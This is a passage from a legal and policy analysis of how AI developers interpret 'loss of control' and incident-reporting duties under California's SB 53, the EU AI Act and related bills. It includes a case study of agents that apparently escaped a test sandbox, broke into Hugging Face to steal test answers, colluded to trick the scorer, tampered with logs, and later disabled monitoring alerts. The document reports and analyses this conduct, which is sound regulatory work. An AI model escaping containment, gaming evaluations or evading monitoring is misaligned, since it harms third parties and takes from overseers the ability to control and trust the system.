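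In the EU, however, independent experts decided some of this before developers did. Thirteen of them led the drafting of the Code over eleven months, and more than 1,000 participants from industry, universities, governments and civil society commented on it. By the time a company writes its framework, the experts have already decided that it must assess loss of control and roughly what the term means. In California, the company has to work out for itself what "evading the control" of a developer involves.

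When a developer decides whether to report an event, its reading of the terms can keep the event out of official view altogether. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must ask why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A company that reports therefore supplies a short legal argument along with the facts, but the office never sees the reasoning of a company that decides not to report.

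If a company does not report an incident, members of the public can, although the office is required to review only developers' reports and may ignore the public's. More usefully, SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. If one of them has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the act by failing to report, she can tell the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. This is a check on self-serving interpretations, but it depends on an employee disagreeing strongly enough to report the company.

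### Bound by its own words

SB 53 penalises a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to comply with its own framework. The promises a developer publishes in its framework therefore become legal duties, which gives it a reason to promise less.

Suppose the company in the sandbox case is drafting its section on loss of control. One version commits it to run no agent unless an engineer has shown within the past month that she can shut it down in five minutes. The other commits it to "maintain appropriate measures to preserve human oversight". The company intends to hold monthly drills either way. One missed drill would violate the exact version, but under the loose version it would at most give someone grounds to argue that the company had broken its commitment. The company's lawyers will therefore prefer the loose version, although the public would learn much more from the exact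 one.

A vague promise can still be risky for the company. After an escape, the Attorney General could argue that the company's measures were not "appropriate", and a court might agree. Courts also tend to read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might read a framework the same way. An exact promise that is easy to keep, such as a shutdown drill every two years, would be safer. SB 53 therefore rewards undemanding promises, whether vague or exact.

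The act also lets a developer weaken its framework later, as long as it does so openly. The developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, but no official has to accept the justification. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argued when it announced its compliance plans that the law prevents companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly".

Another rule in the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. In a forum discussion below *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explanation of the act, one commenter argued that the rule gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. Others replied that companies cannot stay silent, since the act also requires them to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Both points seem right,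 because companies must publish these documents but can still leave remarks about risk out of blog posts and interviews.

At least two companies now keep their legal commitments separate from their wider ones. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates Anthropic's compliance framework to 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and describes Anthropic as the first major developer to publish such a plan. Anthropic's older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers specific regulatory obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

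Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, attributes this to the drafting incentive. She describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic says the voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from what regulators require. The two explanations are compatible, since a company might sincerely want a policy more ambitious than the law and also want to avoid penalties for falling short of that policy.

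Separating the documents may protect a company less than it appears to. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A voluntary policy can easily fit that definition, so the Attorney General could argue that it is binding whatever the company calls it. The company would reply that the act requires one framework, which it has already published. Even if the company won, the rule on misleading statements would still apply to the voluntary policy's claims about current practices, though it would be harder to apply to promises about the future.

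### How companies turn loss of control into thresholds

Company staff need something they can test for before they release a model. Loss of control is an event, so they cannot find it in a model that is still under control. Companies therefore test for a capability or tendency that could lead to it, and they have not all chosen the same one.

xAI chose lying. According to Gallagher, its framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Its explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act by themselves, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just below the threshold at 49%.

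This is the clearest threshold of the group, and everybody could see the apparent breach within days. But xAI could still dispute which models the threshold covered. The threshold may also have little to do with control, since an agent that never lies might still break out of a test environment, and one that lies constantly might be too incompetent to do so.

OpenAI relies mostly on dangerous capabilities. According to Future AGI, a software vendor, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks three categories with formal thresholds: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework itself links self-improvement to "new challenges for human control of AI systems". Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, which seem closer to loss of control, are only research categories. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* gives loss of control its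 own risk tiers.

Google DeepMind's thresholds come closer to the EU's definition. Future AGI describes an April 2026 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with critical capability levels for misalignment and resistance to shutdown, as well as for misuse and automated AI research. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons but none for loss of control. A large developer could hardly defend that omission under SB 53 today, because evading control is part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

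Anthropic's older policy addressed loss of control in terms of autonomy. A review of company safety practices by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the policy's thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for autonomous AI research, and its checkpoint for general autonomy. When discussing CBRN capabilities, Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Its compliance framework now covers "AI sabotage and loss of control" by name, with a tiered system for evaluating models.

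These choices can lead to different verdicts on the same model. The agent in the sandbox case is good at finding its way out of a network, but it doesn't lie and it stops when told to. It would pass xAI's honesty test and probably stay below a threshold for shutdown resistance, but it might exceed one for hacking ability. Each test is a reasonable way to detect something that could lead to a loss of control, and neither SB 53 nor the Code ranks them.

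Several of the frameworks changed in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, introduces regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and a procedure for external review. Gallagher reports that it also drops the company's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the original had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but his account shows how a firm threshold can distort the measurement when the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and bears the consequences of a bad result.

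OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November it had added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the bodies that may check its decisions. Both may well be strict, but they belong to the organisation whose decisions they review.

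### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 may become the first test of SB 53. It concerned a sentence that OpenAI had written, and people could argue about it without interpreting "loss of control" or "catastrophic risk".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that writes software, describes the model's launch as the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but took this precaution because it could not rule out that it did.

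Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, a Fortune article, reports that the Midas Project then alleged that the High classification also triggered safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. If the framework required them, the release violated both the framework and, as a result, SB 53.

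OpenAI answered that the safeguards were not required. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal use of a High-cybersecurity model required the safeguards. It explained that it had meant they are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

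Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". The Midas Project added that if the wording really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

Whether OpenAI had complied probably depended on which reading applied. The company was monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards that its framework uses for internal deployment risks. On OpenAI's reading, the standard did not apply yet. If the Midas Project's reading was correct, OpenAI would have had great difficulty showing that it met its own standard.

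Some evidence favours the critics. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new framework, mentioned in passing that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered this kind of safeguard. It was written long before the dispute, when GPT-5.3-Codex did not exist, so the commentator had no stake in that model. Gallagher reports that two other outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the language unambiguous. In Diver's terms, agreement among readers suggests that a rule is transparent. But this sample is small and self-selected, since people who had no objection to OpenAI's reading had little reason to publish an opinion.

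OpenAI's reading also has a practical weakness. The company wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes, such as a test of how well models use a computer terminal. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If a safeguard applies only above a level the company has not defined, the company's own experts decide when it applies, and outsiders have no threshold to check that decision against.

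The disagreement was over whether the clause had one condition or two, which is a matter of ambiguity, not open texture. OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity with one sentence, and it promised to do so in a future version. In the meantime, the company had acted on the less demanding reading.

However, the same system card records a much more cautious decision. OpenAI applied the High classification without proof that it was warranted, which brought extra safeguards against misuse by outsiders. A company that always chose the least demanding reading would have waited for proof. The episode is better evidence that developers are the first to interpret their duties than that they always interpret them narrowly.

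California's Attorney General did not settle the matter publicly. A representative told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing state law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 provides no way to get an official interpretation of a framework before a release, and only the Attorney General can sue over a breach. Encode and the Midas Project could therefore publish their objections but could not take the question to court under the act.

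The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models had worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was obvious. The article mentions no official ruling on the February complaint.

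By then another threshold was in dispute. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models had reached it, but he conceded that the wording left room for dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws exploited in the Hugging Face attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the threshold.

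A few weeks later, OpenAI was more cautious with a different model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still unreleased. Before making a final determination, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The attack may have made OpenAI more willing to be cautious than it was in February, but the company still decided when the threshold applied.

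### Should developers decide first?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that governments risk locking in ineffective rules if they regulate early and exposing the public to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

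The argument about expertise is fairly strong for thresholds. If California's legislators had put a numerical threshold for dangerous autonomy into SB 53 in 2025, they would have chosen it before even the companies knew how to measure such autonomy. Soder and Prović give the same reason for the AI Act's broad terms: specific rules about a fast-moving technology can be obsolete before anyone applies them. And when five companies try different tests for loss of control, regulators can eventually compare the results, which they could not do if every company had to use the same poor test.

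But while expertise is a reason to let developers propose an interpretation, it does not follow that their interpretation should stand until somebody sues. OpenAI knew far more than the Midas Project about what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, but it had no comparable advantage in interpreting its own sentence about when safeguards apply, except that it knew what it had meant to write. It also had the most to lose from the stricter reading.

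Gallagher thinks the approach fails because developers control both the standard and the assessment. She argues that an outside auditor would not solve this, because a company can easily pass an audit against a framework that requires little. She wants independent bodies to write the standards, as they do in financial accounting. She cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who holds the opposite view that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because nobody yet knows what the best standards are. Gallagher grants that legislators should not write the technical standards, so the two mainly disagree about whether companies should.

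Her evidence is limited because the Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its collection will include few cases in which a company kept one to its own disadvantage. Her examples also don't fully support her prediction that self-written rules will converge on the weakest ones. Neither OpenAI's handling of Astra nor the increase in the number of companies with any framework fits that prediction well.

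The case for delegation depends heavily on verification, which is still weak in California. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and summaries but has no power to test a model or reject a threshold. Companies can submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" of their own. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how the law works.

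Few people could do this checking, and companies and governments compete for them. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

Some developers now accept that a public body should be able to overrule them. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers should test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, that authority would include stopping a release. Developers would still interpret the terms first, but the agency could disagree with them before the model reached the public.

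## Did the AI incidents of 2026 count as loss of control under the law?

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured, although most people would call it a loss of control. Its status under European law is less certain, but OpenAI informed the AI Office.

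### What the agents damaged, and who knew

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and was relying on a sandbox to contain the agents. After escaping the sandbox, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

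The known damage was limited. The Record reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, which programs use to log in to one another. The company found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, but was still checking whether they had reached partners' or customers' data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

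Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were already exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

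Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out that its agents were behind the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a different account, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. In this account, OpenAI investigated by itself, then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It discovered that Hugging Face had already revoked them and that OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack. On both accounts, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

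The date a developer learns of an incident matters because the reporting period often starts then. A developer that monitors its agents poorly learns of incidents later, so its deadline for reporting them is later too.

The argument for calling this a loss of control is stronger than in the hypothetical sandbox case, because OpenAI learned only afterwards that its agents were responsible.

### Three categories that depend on harm

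Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. Nobody was hurt, so the category for stolen weights would not apply even if the agents had copied a model's weights.

The mass-harm category is also a poor fit, since Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. The state could still argue that a risk materialises once the dangerous event begins, because the attack resembles a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Many companies build on models they download from Hugging Face, so the damage could have spread widely if the agents had planted malicious code in popular ones. But the agents were looking for test answers, and the state would have to base its argument on a wider attack that never took place.

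The loss-of-control category also fails for lack of an injury, so OpenAI never had to decide, for this purpose, whether it had lost control.

Anthropic had similar incidents. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that some of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. These categories exclude them for the same reasons, unless somebody was injured or the damage was enormous.

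### The deception category

The remaining category applies, even without harm, when deception subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Better evidence came a month later in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to trick the scorer, the program that marked the test, into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

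This looks deceptive, but perhaps not in the way the act requires. A scorer measures how well a model performs and is not obviously part of the developer's "controls or monitoring", so OpenAI could argue that deceiving it doesn't count. The state would have a stronger case with the logs if engineers relied on them to watch the agents. It probably doesn't matter whether the tampering worked, since the act covers a model that "uses" deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, and a failed attempt seems to fit that wording.

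The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI much. The company was running a test, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the test was designed to elicit hacking ability on a set task, not deception or an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that any test of offensive hacking encourages a model to get past the defences around it. But the exception is probably meant to spare developers from filing a report every time an honesty test catches a model lying, which is very different from an attack on another company's servers.

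Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet. Better hacking ability makes catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this attack was a long way from mass injury. The best reply comes from OpenAI's own statements. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". An official could quote these statements to argue that the attack demonstrated increased risk.

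OpenAI could answer that the attack only revealed an existing risk, since the model was just as dangerous the day before. But if the baseline is OpenAI's earlier estimate of the risk, the attack may well demonstrate an increase.

The category applies only if all three conditions are satisfied: deception, the evaluation exception and increased risk. If a lawyer gives each a 60% chance of being satisfied and treats them as independent, the chance that the category applies is only about 22%. Arnold and Llerena also see a circularity, because officials often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until they have the details that a report is supposed to provide.

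A later OpenAI incident may fit the category better. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring than cheating on a test is. Someone would still have to decide whether the agents did it by deception and whether it showed materially increased risk.

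### California's view, and Wiener's

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state's position agrees with the plain reading of the harm-based categories and adopts the narrower reading of deception. OpenAI therefore did not have to defend a narrow reading against the state.

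Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original draft. Wiener has an interest in defending his earlier bill, but its definition of a reportable incident was broader than SB 53's.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in asking AI companies to negotiate a voluntary safety pact that third parties would verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the pact to replace government action. When they made the request, two of the three state laws they had written had not yet taken effect.

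California might have learned little even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena note that existing state laws require not much more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Officials would still not know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long it took to stop the agents, or whether similar incidents had happened before.

### Europe: an easier trigger, but only for some companies

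Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) also report, in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. They conclude that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

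The law gives some grounds for both parts of that conclusion. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, observes that many of the terms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident are undefined or vaguely described. The attack did not kill anyone, and it is hard to call it a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. There are two better arguments for treating it as a serious incident:

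- The attack may have seriously harmed property. This would be easier to show if stolen data and the cost of cleaning up count as property damage.
- It may have breached EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so this argument becomes fairly strong if the agents reached personal data.

The second argument depends partly on what data happened to be on the servers, so an equally alarming attack that took only test answers might not qualify.

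The Commission has drafted guidance on what "serious incident" means. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the draft applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and does not cover the separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The Code of Practice is easier to apply, because the attack fits its category of serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI told the Commission before making its public statement on 21 July, which came five days after Hugging Face's announcement. It may well have met the Code's five-day deadline, but that depends on the day it learned its models were involved.

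OpenAI has signed the Code, but according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Meta has not. If one of Meta's models carried out the same attack, Meta could argue that only the list of harms in the AI Act mattered.

A developer may also be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply. According to MLex (2026), the Act exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but it is unclear whether a contained test stays exempt if the model escapes into the real world. The attack by OpenAI's models involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an internal research model. An attack by an internal model alone would fit the exemption more easily.

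The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His reading fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to let companies experiment without exposing the public. But a company deciding whether to report would know only that internal use might count as market placement, because the Commission has not said when it would.

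The Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time of the attack. According to Soares, the duties on providers had applied since 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine them only on 2 August 2026.

### A report that OpenAI may not have owed

OpenAI later reported an incident that was even harder to fit into the AI Act's definition. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a blog post for a training firm, notes that nobody had died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had nevertheless filed a serious incident report, but did not say when it arrived or under which article it was filed.

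This is evidence against the claim that companies always do the least the law allows. Hennis thinks the Code helped, because its signatories agree that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. He also notes that OpenAI had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading would have looked bad.

But this was an unusual month for OpenAI. The Commission had gained its power to fine companies a few weeks earlier, and according to MLex it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Even if OpenAI was generous about which incidents it reported, it may not have reported this one promptly. Hennis cites a Reuters article saying that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before disclosing it, and the activity there dated from the spring.

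A complete incident report should contain more in Europe than in California. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists what the European report should include, such as any failure or circumvention of the provider's safeguards and evidence of any related pattern, such as data on near misses. A company that lacks some facts at first can file what it knows and record the gaps. This partly solves the circularity that Arnold and Llerena see in American laws.

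But reporting had not answered all of the Commission's questions by November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a further request asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

### The same attack under other laws and bills

The New York and Illinois laws, which share California's definition, would give the same result as SB 53.

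SB 1047 used a different test. Its final text would have given developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. Such an event could be a model acting by itself in ways that no user had requested, or a critical failure of the developer's technical controls. It is clear that the agents acted without a request and that the controls failed. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of a critical harm, much as it could under SB 53's deception category, but the state would not have needed to show deception or injury. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 had a similar test, but later amendments replaced it with SB 53's.

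The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario fits the facts most easily. It includes a system that acts against its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The agents at least went beyond their intended scope when they left the sandbox. However, the bill would use the definition mainly in a federal testing programme, so calling the attack an "adverse AI incident" would not by itself oblige OpenAI to report it.

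| Law or bill | Did it apply in July 2026? | Would the attack qualify? | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | No injury, and damage far below $1 billion. The deception category has several doubtful conditions |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | No, both start in January 2027 | Probably not | The same definition as California's |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | Unclear | Whether the attack seriously harmed property or breached fundamental-rights obligations, and whether the research exemption applies |
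| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that had signed it, including OpenAI | Probably | A serious cybersecurity breach needs no injury |
| SB 1047 | No, the governor vetoed it in 2024 | Probably | No harm needed, but the event must demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm |
| Frontier Act | No, it is a bill | Yes, on almost any reading of "loss of control" | No harm condition for a loss of control |
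| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No, it is a bill | Yes, as an "adverse AI incident" | The agents operated beyond the intended scope |

### OpenAI's proposed amendment and its disclosure framework

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, in a request quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

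Engadget calls this a reversal, saying OpenAI opposed "the bill" in 2024, but the bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes a change of emphasis instead. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones. In the letter, OpenAI warned about the cost of fragmented regulation but did not mention SB 53.

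OpenAI's wording avoids both of SB 53's problems with the Hugging Face attack. It does not require an injury, and it describes conduct that an engineer can look for, without using the words "loss of control". But it is quite narrow, and though it would cover the theft of Hugging Face's data, it might not cover the takeover of a public wiki, where the agents may not have reached anything confidential. OpenAI asked that developers monitor for these incidents, but the passage Engadget quotes does not mention reporting them to the government.

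Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". By contrast, SB 53's deception category requires a report only if an event demonstrates a material increase in risk. If OpenAI keeps the promise, the public will learn about many incidents that no American law requires the company to report. But OpenAI decides what to disclose under the framework and can change its terms.

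Reporting by Reuters gives some reason to be cautious about relying on such promises. OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

### California sues under older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its conduct is a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. As of the filing, no court had ruled on either claim.

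The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI also misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies, and its agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information. The Attorney General rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable.

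The complaint also uses the term that SB 53 leaves undefined, alleging that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The wording is the state's, and the complaint does not quote OpenAI's admission. IBTimes UK adds that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint alleges that OpenAI then refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

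The suit does not appear to depend on SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. The allegation about internal policies would fit such an argument, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but the caption and introduction do not show whether the state makes that argument.

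OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He added that it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. His statement does not address the allegation that OpenAI knew its test environment was unsafe.

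"Unfair" and "nuisance" are broader than anything in SB 53, and legislators did not write them with AI agents in mind. Yet the state could use them to bring a case over an attack that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. This gives some support to the argument that vague terms let enforcement adapt, but the support is limited until a court accepts the state's claims. OpenAI may also object that such broad terms did not give it fair notice of what the law required.

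A lawsuit is also a poor substitute for a reporting duty. California sued four months after the attack and says it still lacks details that a good incident report would have contained.

### Vague term or precise threshold?

Arnold and Llerena think the laws set harm thresholds far too high for a reporting duty that takes little effort to meet, and rely too much on concepts that are hard to define, such as loss of control and deception.

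In the loss-of-control category, the reporting gap came from the harm threshold, which is the most precise part of the definition. If California had defined "loss of control" so exactly that every reader agreed it covered the Hugging Face attack, the attack would still not have been reportable under that category, because nobody was hurt. If California had instead left the term undefined but deleted the words "causing death or bodily injury", OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack.

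The vague terms matter more in the deception category, which has no harm threshold. Clearer definitions of "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" might have included the attack, or might have excluded it. For example, a definition that limited deception to hiding from human supervisors might leave out an agent that tricks a scoring program.

The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is fairly precise, yet it probably covers the Hugging Face attack because it specifies the kind of event rather than the number of victims. Arnold and Llerena prefer a broader rule. They want developers to report any incident that is likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks, and they want an agency to be able to refine the categories later. The attack would easily meet that test. However, the developer would be the first to judge whether an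 incident was surprising enough to report, and a company that had ignored several warnings might claim not to be surprised.

Without a harm threshold, developers would also have to decide which events to count as losses of control. The complaint's figure of over 80 incidents depends on what someone at OpenAI or in the Attorney General's office chose to count. The number could have been in the thousands if they had included every agent that briefly exceeded its instructions, or close to zero if they had included only agents that resisted being shut down.

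## Do vague duties make firms do too little or too much?

The incidents of 2026 suggest that vague duties can make firms do either too little or too much. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex under the less demanding reading of its own framework, and later filed a report in Europe that it may not have owed. Researchers studying vague duties in other industries also find both reactions. A firm's choice seems to depend mostly on how much it would lose by guessing wrong and on whether anyone checks.

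### What rules and standards cost

The choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers must decide in advance what people should do. Standards cost more to apply, because everyone must work out what the standard requires before acting, and a court must do so again afterwards.

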